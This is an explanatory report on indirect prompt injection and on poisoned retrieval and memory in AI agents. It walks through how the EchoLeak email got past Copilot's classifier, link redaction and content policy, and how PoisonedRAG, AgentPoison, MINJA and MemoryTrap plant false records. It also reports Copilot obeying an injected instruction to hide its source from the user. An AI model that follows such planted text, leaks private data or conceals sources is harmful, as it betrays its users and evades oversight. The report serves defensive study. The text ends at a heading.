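# Poisoned inputs to AI agents and the machine-learning filters meant to catch them

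## How data can act as a command to an AI agent, and what a filter does about it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools (search, email, files, code) in a loop to carry out a user's task. Much of what it reads comes from other people, through emails, web pages and shared documents. The user's instructions and this material both reach the model in ordinary language, so a stranger can put a sentence in an email that the agent carries out as though the user had asked for it. In EchoLeak, a flaw researchers disclosed in June 2025, one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. A common countermeasure is a second machine-learning model that screens incoming material before the agent relies on it.

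### The agent loop

When a user types "summarise my inbox", the software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, and the user's request. The model predicts a continuation of that text, in this case a short structured message that calls the email tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result (the tool output) to the end of the text, then runs the model again on the whole text. The model may then call another tool, for instance to open an attachment, or write the summary.

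*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides this cycle into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, looks up records in a database if it has one, reasons about a plan if its developer wants it to, and generates a tool call. The environment then runs the tool, and the result joins the agent's context. The cycle repeats from the database lookup. The stranger's email enters the context at the sixth step. By the time the model writes its summary, the request and every message in the inbox are parts of one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

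Role labels separate the stretches of text in a model's input. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Developers also train models to rank these roles, with tool output at the bottom, and to use that output without obeying any instructions in it. But each label is only a few tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

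A role label can also be a weak signal. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The style of the writing affected the classification more than the label did. The result was similar for text that sounded like a user's but carried a tool label, as an email containing a request would. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot be applied directly to closed commercial models.

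### Three kinds of poisoning, and two kinds of attacker

Security researchers use the word "poisoning" for attacks at three different points. Training-data poisoning plants content in a model's training data, so the model changes and stays changed for everyone who uses it. An attacker can also poison the records that an agent stores and looks up, such as a company's document database or the agent's own notes from earlier sessions. This leaves the model unchanged. The false record does harm only when a search retrieves it, and deleting it removes the source of the harm. The third point is live content, such as this morning's email or a web page the agent just opened.

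Here, "input poisoning" covers both stored records and live content. Wang and colleagues instead group retrieval databases with training sets as "supply-chain" inputs, reasoning that most research treats both as trusted. The difference between the two matters a good deal when building a filter, because a filter on the agent's inputs can screen a stored record when it is retrieved, just as it would an email, but acts too late to catch a poisoned training set.

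Poisoned input can mislead an agent without giving it a command, as when a record contains the wrong bank account number. Injection, short for indirect prompt injection, refers only to instructions that a third party plants in material the agent reads.

The name "indirect prompt injection" has two origins. In September 2022 the software developer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed "prompt injection" for a weakness in applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. (The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but Willison's post popularised it.) These applications added a user's input to a prompt that the developer had already written, and Riley Goodside had just shown that the input could override the prompt. The attacker in those examples was the user. In February 2023 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect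 prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party who never touches the user's session and only leaves text where the user's application is likely to retrieve it. They showed that this worked against Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4, and against their own test applications, and they compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaking, which attacks the safety filters built into a model, from prompt injection, which attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, seeking something the model's developer has forbidden, but is the victim in an indirect injection. A filter can look for forbidden subjects to catch jailbreaks, but injections often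 contain none, because the same request to forward a document is harmless from the user and harmful from a stranger.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Ordinary software has had a version of this problem for nearly thirty years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless website builds its query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the query does. One defence is input validation, which means checking that input has the expected form before using it. For example, a field for someone's age accepts only digits. A stronger defence for SQL is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains, so the defence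 also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

In the first post, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one slot for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate slots for instruction and input, and that injection through the input slot still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection", unlike SQL injection. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the first post saying that parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

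Commands are hard to tell from data partly because English, unlike SQL, has no formal grammar that separates the two. "Please send me the figures by Friday" is information if the user wants a summary, but a task if the user has told the agent to handle colleagues' requests. Wang and colleagues argue that agents often have to act on what they find, such as by following a configuration file, yet most benchmarks for defences leave such tasks out, so a defence can score well by suppressing the material a working agent would need.

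The problem also lies partly in the model. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because the engine handles them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prefer its instructions, marking data as data and detecting attacks are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner has to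 manage a risk that never fully goes away.

Designers should therefore rely mainly on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. An application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" injection.

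In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build a distinction between commands and data into the model itself. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding in a command as in an email. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that the two versions differ from the first layer onwards. The application has to mark which tokens are data, as an email client can do for the text of each email. The researchers fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with this method, using no examples of attacks in the training data. They compared them with conventional models that had only special markers and a written explanation of which part was which. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate (the share of test injections that worked) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one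 benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another.

So a model can learn to separate instructions from data better than current models do, and the NCSC's word "inherently" is perhaps too strong for every possible architecture. But ASIDE only made attacks rarer, and did so in single exchanges rather than an agent's loop, whereas a parameterised SQL query rules injection out. Even perfect separation would not help against the wrong bank account number, because an agent would correctly treat the number as data and then use it.

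### Learned filters and their two kinds of error

A learned filter is a machine-learning model that labels input as safe or suspect before the agent relies on it. In the inbox example, the email tool returns twenty messages, and the filter scores each one before its text enters the agent's context. A developer can also place the filter in front of a document store or use it to check the agent's notes before they go into memory. Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, the filter learns from labelled examples, so it can catch wordings that nobody listed. How well it does this depends on how closely a new attack resembles the old ones.

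When the filter flags an email, the system can block the whole message or remove the suspect passage and let the rest through. It can also pass the message on with a warning to the user or the agent, or send it for a second check by a person or a slower, more capable model. The choice determines how serious a mistake will be. If the system blocks a genuine message from the bank, the summary omits it and the user may never know, while a needless second check wastes only some time and money.

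A filter produces a false negative when it lets a poisoned input through, and a false positive when it flags a harmless one, such as a security newsletter that quotes an example of injection. The detection rate is the share of poisoned inputs that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most filters give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more poisoned inputs through, and lowering it does the reverse.

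Suppose a filter gives two poisoned emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.7, it catches one of the two attacks and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches both attacks but also flags one of the three harmless emails. No threshold separates the two groups, because one harmless email scored higher than one of the attacks.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures this overlap without using a threshold. It is the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gets 1.0. The five emails form six pairs of one attack and one harmless message, and the filter ranks five of the six correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing filters but is a poor guide to how one will perform in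 use, where harmless messages far outnumber attacks and even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms.

Filters of this sort need little computation compared with the alternatives. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, sorted by where they intervene: on the text before it reaches the model, in the model itself, or on the actions the agent tries to take. Defences on the text were efficient but did not protect robustly against sophisticated attacks. Defences on the actions set firmer limits, but they either required up to three times the computation of an undefended agent or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

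A filter is also vulnerable because it has to process the attacker's text, as Willison pointed out in the post that named prompt injection. Some people had proposed asking a language model whether an injection had taken place. Willison reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text included a line addressed to the detector, and the detector reported no injection. A classifier that only returns a score has no instructions to override, but an attacker can still search for text that it scores wrongly.

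### The precedent of spam filters

The same thing happened with email two decades earlier. Early spam filters based on naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, learned from labelled mail how strongly each word indicated spam and added up the evidence. They worked well at first. Then, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recounted in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), spammers learned to fool them by adding innocent words, which lowered the total below the threshold, and by breaking up incriminating words with punctuation. When the filters' makers adjusted, the spammers found new tricks.

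Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. The filter is penalised for each error. The spammer gains from each message that gets through but loses something with each change to a message, if only because a sales pitch with too many alterations stops selling. The spammer therefore disguises a message only when the smallest loss needed to get it past the filter is less than the gain from delivering it. In their experiments, a filter designed to account for this did much better than one trained in the usual way. They assumed that each side knows the other's losses, which they admitted is unlikely in practice. Their more lasting point is that spammers change their mail in response to the filter, so its accuracy on past mail can overstate its accuracy on future mail.

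Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian spam filters and noticed that firms selling such filters tended to think the danger small, while their competitors tended to think it large. In Graham-Cumming's own tests of 2004, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. An attack that used feedback about which messages had arrived found words that worked, but only after 10,000 messages to a single user, and switching off remote images in email cut off the feedback. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable", provided that spammers got no feedback and that filters retrained regularly. It is harder to deny attackers feedback when they can test against a private copy of the filter.

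Retraining a filter also creates a risk, because an attacker can target the mail it learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), demonstrated this kind of attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of *s* / (*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail that does. It then combines the scores of the most telling words into one score for the message. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is marked "unsure".

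Nelson and colleagues studied an attacker who sends mail that the victim's filter correctly learns as spam, but that is full of words ordinary people use. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw spam score of 0.09. After 100 more spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.67, which makes legitimate mail that uses it look more like spam. With control of 1% of the training messages, the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would give up on the filter. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the poisoned messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

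A narrower version of the attack tried to make the filter wrongly flag one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in that message, the filter changed its classification 60% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. One reset the thresholds to suit the shifted scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all spam landed in the "unsure" band. The other measured how much each new message damaged the filter's accuracy on a sample of known mail, and refused to train on the harmful ones. In a small trial, it caught every message of the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the narrow attack, because that attack targets a message that has yet to arrive, so the damage may not show in a test on old mail.

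## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security start-up Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft already had a machine-learning filter to keep such emails away from Copilot's model, but it missed this one.

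### What Copilot could read, and why no click was needed

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's workplace data and adds what it finds to the model's context before the model answers. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the search covered the mailbox, files in OneDrive and Office, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone could add to the material it searched by emailing an employee. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including retrieved documents and the earlier conversation.

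Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it works without the victim opening a message or following a link. EchoLeak fits that description, although the employee did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email from the mailbox. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, the email enters the context only in response to a question.

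### From discovery to repair

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder, told Goldman that the team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April 2025 but found related problems in May. The repair took five months in all, which Gruss thought was very slow. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing, and the two companies announced the flaw on June 11. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

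GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both organizations rated the attack as easy to carry out, requiring no account and no action by a user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might also alter some data.

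Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Ravia knew of none either. Three days after the announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Probably no customers were affected, but a victim would have had little chance of noticing the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, points out that the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image.

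### Four controls that failed

The email contained only text and could come from any address. It first had to get past Microsoft's XPIA classifier, which was meant to stop injections before they reached the model. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for what this reference calls injection. Aim's researchers wrote their instructions as if to the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through.

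When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email and placed it in the same context as private documents. Text from outside the organisation then led the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". This is the confused deputy that David C described, because the stranger had no right to read the documents but Copilot did. Reddy and Gujral see it as a breach of the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its current task requires.

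Copilot could not send emails by itself, so to get private data out, the researchers had the model put it into a web address in its answer. Any request for that address would deliver the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft's second control, link redaction, was supposed to remove links to outside websites from answers before the user saw them. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed others that worked equally well. At this point an attacker could steal data if the employee clicked the link.

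The researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. The third control, a content security policy, lists the sites from which a page may load material such as images, so it stopped the browser from contacting an unknown server. However, the list included Microsoft services that fetch material from other sites. A route through SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation, but one through Teams required no action.

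Copilot also normally names the sources for its answers, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The researchers' email included an instruction not to mention the email, and the model followed the instruction.

Only the first of these controls, the classifier, was a learned filter. Link redaction and the content security policy were fixed rules, and naming sources depended on the model behaving as its developers intended. If either fixed rule had worked, the zero-click version would have failed even though the classifier missed the email.

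### Why the classifier could not go by the text alone

Ravia attributes the classifier's miss partly to a shortage of good training data. Injections can be about any subject, in any tone or language, and there are few collections of realistic examples. More data would help, but Ravia also argues that detecting the instructions was "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" because they could so easily have been meant for the email's recipient.

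Like the colleague's request for figures by Friday, a sentence can be information or a task, depending on what the user asked. It can also be an attack. Suppose an outside accountant, or someone impersonating one, writes to an employee, "Please send me the payroll totals for March." If the employee only asks Copilot how much the company spent on wages, and Copilot responds by sending the totals to the sender, it has followed a third party's command that the user never approved.

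A classifier that reads only the email receives the same words in every case, so it has to give them the same score. If 1,000 emails contain the sentence and one is hostile, the classifier can either flag them all and raise 999 false alarms or flag none and miss the attack. Changing the threshold or adding training data doesn't help, because the difference lies outside the text. Considering the sender and the user's request as well would settle some of these cases, but a filter that screens mail on arrival runs before the user has made the request.

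The EchoLeak email was less ambiguous than the accountant's. It contained a request for sensitive information from elsewhere in the model's context, and Ravia considers this reference to material outside the email the clearest warning sign in the attack. A classifier trained to notice it might well have caught the email. But ordinary business emails often refer to other documents too, so a filter that flagged every such reference would flag a great deal of harmless mail. Aim was selling a guardrail against scope violations, which gave it a commercial reason to stress the weakness of existing filters, like the competitors of Bayesian spam filters in Graham-Cumming's review.

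Reddy and Gujral think Microsoft's classifier would have flagged a cruder email that addressed Copilot by name and told it to ignore its instructions. This is plausible, but they had no access to the classifier and ran no experiments.

### Microsoft's reply

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, which does not mention EchoLeak by name. The article divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem.

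Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, is therefore probabilistic. It is a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating as new ones appear. Other companies can use it in their own applications through the Azure cloud service. When it flags a text, the application has to block the text or take another defensive action, and security staff can receive an alert. Microsoft does not say whether Prompt Shields is the classifier that let the EchoLeak email through.

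Spotlighting, another of the measures, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Microsoft describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special symbol throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- Encoding converts the text into a simple code that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request.

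In each version, the system prompt also tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text. Ordinary software adds the marks by a fixed rule, but the defence works only if the model, a learned system, follows that instruction. Microsoft therefore classes spotlighting as probabilistic, although it had introduced the method as "a powerful technique to neutralize poisoned content". The three versions differ in how well they prevent injections and how much they interfere with the user's task. Researchers have since tested spotlighting against attackers who adapt to it, as a later section describes.

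Spotlighting has an advantage over a classifier in the accountant's case because it does not require judging whether the sentence is hostile. The software marks the whole email because it came from outside. But the model may then refuse a request in the email that the user wanted it to carry out.

Microsoft's remaining measures limit the damage when an injection succeeds. Companies can label sensitive files and restrict which of them Copilot uses. Ravia believed that no setting available to administrators would have prevented EchoLeak, but such restrictions could have reduced the amount of data the attack could reach. Microsoft also uses fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out, such as images and certain untrusted links. Another fixed rule requires a user to approve some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted, though the approval itself depends on the user's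 judgement. Microsoft's researchers have also worked on controlling how information flows through an agent, which the section on CaMeL covers.

Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". In separate guidance, Microsoft advises developers to assume injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. The NCSC's position is similar. Under this approach, the learned filter only reduces the number of attacks that the other controls must handle.

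EchoLeak also shows the limits of the deterministic guarantee. Microsoft describes blocking leaks through images after an earlier report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and says it looks for variants whenever it fixes such a flaw. Yet EchoLeak still sent data out through an image. A fixed rule covers only the cases its developers thought to include, and here they had overlooked some ways of writing a link and some of what approved services could do.

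Such gaps are still easier to close than gaps in a classifier. Once engineers know about an overlooked way of writing a link, they can add it to the rule and test that the rule removes every link of that form. Training a classifier on the EchoLeak email does not ensure that it will catch the next email, which may be worded differently. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes to Copilot included removing some kinds of links and images from incoming outside material. Microsoft reportedly also added options to exclude outside messages from some answers, which makes Copilot safer but may cause it to miss a relevant email.

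Reddy and Gujral also judged which defences would have stopped each stage of the attack. They expected that marking outside text would help against the injection but would not reliably stop the zero-click leak, and that a stricter content security policy would stop the leak. They refer to "our tests" in their table of results but say elsewhere that they ran none, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

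### How far one incident can be generalised

EchoLeak shows that a determined team could get an injection past a major company's production classifier and do serious harm with it, but not how often the classifier catches injections. Aim did not report how many emails its researchers tried before one worked, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many real injections the classifier had stopped. Flaws receive CVE numbers when attacks succeed, so a list of incidents would look much the same whether a filter caught half of all attacks or 99% of them. The false-positive rate is also missing, so we can't tell whether Microsoft could have set a stricter threshold without flagging too many harmless inputs.

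Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so the incident was less isolated than the phrase "first zero-click" suggests. Those attacks all relied on what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Zenity Labs, another security company, reports in *EchoLeak* that researchers had disclosed this route into Copilot almost a year earlier. Ravia's claim to a first is narrower, because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the hostile material or could steal only limited kinds of data.

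More flaws in Copilot followed. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis combined three bugs into an attack that stole data after one click (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*). On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now at the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). All three got past Microsoft's defences against injection, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, and the researchers said that "too little progress has been made".

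AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. According to Copilot's documentation, outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment, was blocked, but that block also failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks using them.

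In these later cases, the same product failed in a similar way after a year and a half of repairs, so EchoLeak was probably not a single oversight. The cases do not show how often Copilot's filter fails, because the researchers were looking for attacks that worked. Measuring that would require a representative set of attacks, including ones the filter stops, and a large sample of ordinary mail.

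## PoisonedRAG and poisoned memory: false records in what an agent looks up

Copilot retrieved the EchoLeak email because the employee had asked a related question. Many AI systems search for related material before answering, in company documents, web pages or an agent's notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who can add to this material may be able to mislead the system with only a false statement, which a filter trained to find instructions is unlikely to flag.

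### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that were not in its training data. Software first splits the documents into passages. A smaller model, called an encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

When a user asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector too. The retriever scores each stored vector against it, often by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. It picks the passages with the highest scores, typically about five, and the software puts them into the model's context along with the question. The model writes its answer from them.

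Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the question "When does the office close?" becomes (0.9, 0.1). A passage about opening hours at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while one about travel expenses at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the retriever picks the first. But the score measures only relevance, so a passage with the wrong closing time would score about as well as the correct one.

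### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the head of OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the database, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but cannot read the database or query the model. In the "black-box" version of the attack, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever, while in the "white-box" version they have a copy of it, which is realistic when a developer uses a public retriever.

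A planted text must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to pick it (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). The researchers checked the generation condition by giving the model the planted text alone, reasoning that a text that works alone will probably also work alongside others. Meeting only one condition is not enough. On one set of questions, texts designed only for retrieval always reached the model but produced the false answer in just 3% of cases. Texts optimised only to force the answer never reached the model.

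The main tests used three public question sets, each with its own database. From each set, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts at a time, and Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the answers. The table gives the black-box version's attack success rate, which is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer. It includes a test in which the system reworded each question before searching, and another on an agent that could search the database repeatedly.

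| Question set | Clean texts in database | Basic RAG | Question reworded | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 87% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 79% | 52% |

With seven other language models, the attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time. Whether the attacker knew the retriever made little difference. The attack also worked on a large database, succeeding at least 94% of the time among 21 million Wikipedia passages. The black-box attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so an operator who tested the system's general accuracy would probably notice nothing.

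One of the four defences that Zou and colleagues tried was to reword the question so that the planted texts would match it less well. This lowered the attack's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points. Removing duplicates had no effect, because the planted texts all differed. A third defence flagged texts with high perplexity, meaning texts that a language model predicts badly, such as garbled writing. But GPT-4 had written the false claims, so the planted texts were about as fluent as real ones, and any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts.

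The last defence was to retrieve more texts, so that genuine ones would outnumber the planted ones. With 50 texts instead of five, planted texts made up at most a tenth of the total, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Processing 50 texts for every question also takes a lot of computation, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

The highest success rates are partly due to the set-up. The attacker planted five texts per question and the model read five, so planted texts made up 89% to 100% of what it read, and it rarely had a correct source to compare them with. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that plants only one text per question, and it reports better results than earlier methods.

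### From documents to an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory often works like a RAG database, except that it holds records of past tasks. The agent retrieves the records most similar to a new request and uses them as examples, so a false record can change the agent's actions as well as its answers.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (*AgentPoison*, 2024) attacked agents' memory with a hidden trigger, a short phrase chosen so that any request containing it gets a vector far from those of ordinary requests. The attacker plants a few records in the same region, so a request with the phrase retrieves the planted records, while a request without it retrieves genuine ones. The researchers planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 among a medical-records agent's roughly 700 records.

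On average, the retriever returned only planted records for 81% of the requests that contained the trigger. The full attack, including its effect on the outside world (such as a collision), succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract's figure of over 80% for "attack success" matches the retrieval rate, so 63% is the better measure of the danger. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. The two defences tested were a perplexity filter and rewording of requests. With the filter, the success rate was still 47% on the driving agent and 61% on the question-answering agent. With rewording, it was 50% and 62%.

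AgentPoison requires an attacker who can write to the agent's memory and also get the trigger into someone else's request. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that requires neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker's requests lead the agent to write down false reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent stores this as a past success and retrieves it when someone asks about the first patient.

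Across three types of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim produced the error the attacker intended. Some of the agents' memories contained few genuine records, which helped the attack. On one set of medical data, raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 69% to 31%, but on another medical set and a shopping site it stayed above 80%. Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic attack, but Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account.

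They also tried using GPT-4o as a filter to flag suspicious requests. In one version of the instructions, they described the kind of swap used against the medical agents, and in the other they asked about any potential risk.

| Agent | Attacks flagged, specific instructions | Attacks flagged, general instructions | Harmless requests flagged, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III) | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
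| Medical records (eICU) | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Online shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instructions worked very well on the attack they described but caught no others. The general ones missed most attacks on the shopping and question-answering agents, yet flagged 68% of harmless requests in one set of medical data. An operator would have to know the attack in advance to make a usable filter this way.

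### Poisoned memory in products

By early 2026 companies were trying to write to the memories of commercial assistants, mostly to advertise. Microsoft (2026) found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in links that passed through email over 60 days. The companies, all real businesses, had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some offered health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm.

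These requests arrived as if the user had typed them, so a filter that checks only tool outputs would not have screened them. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked, saying only that the effect varied by assistant and over time. It has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours. Copilot users can also inspect and delete their saved memories, but they would need to suspect a problem first.

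OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, a more serious flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code kept notes in memory files and loaded the first 200 lines of them into its system prompt, where they had the same authority as the developer's instructions. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted software project and approved the installation of its packages. A script in the project then overwrote the memory files. The change survived restarts and affected other projects. The agent then recommended storing secret keys in shared source code and gave no warning.

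Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This took away the notes' special authority but did not stop scripts from changing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. Only a check on the memory itself could have caught the poison, because it reached the files through a program rather than through text the agent had read. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes how a single poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents a main agent starts.

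Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams disclosed attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, and that one of the attacks involved poisoned memory. The same month, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that one email could plant a lasting false memory in a personal assistant. They tested agents such as OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files and can check the user's inbox on a schedule while the user is away. The attacker gets no feedback after sending the email, but can practise beforehand on a private copy of a similar agent.

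An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. In 56 test cases, 87.5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack still worked against defences on the input, in the model and in the surrounding system. One software update fixed MemoryTrap's route into the system prompt, but a single update is unlikely to fix this weakness, which comes from letting an agent decide what to remember from a stranger's email.

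### A false fact contains no instruction

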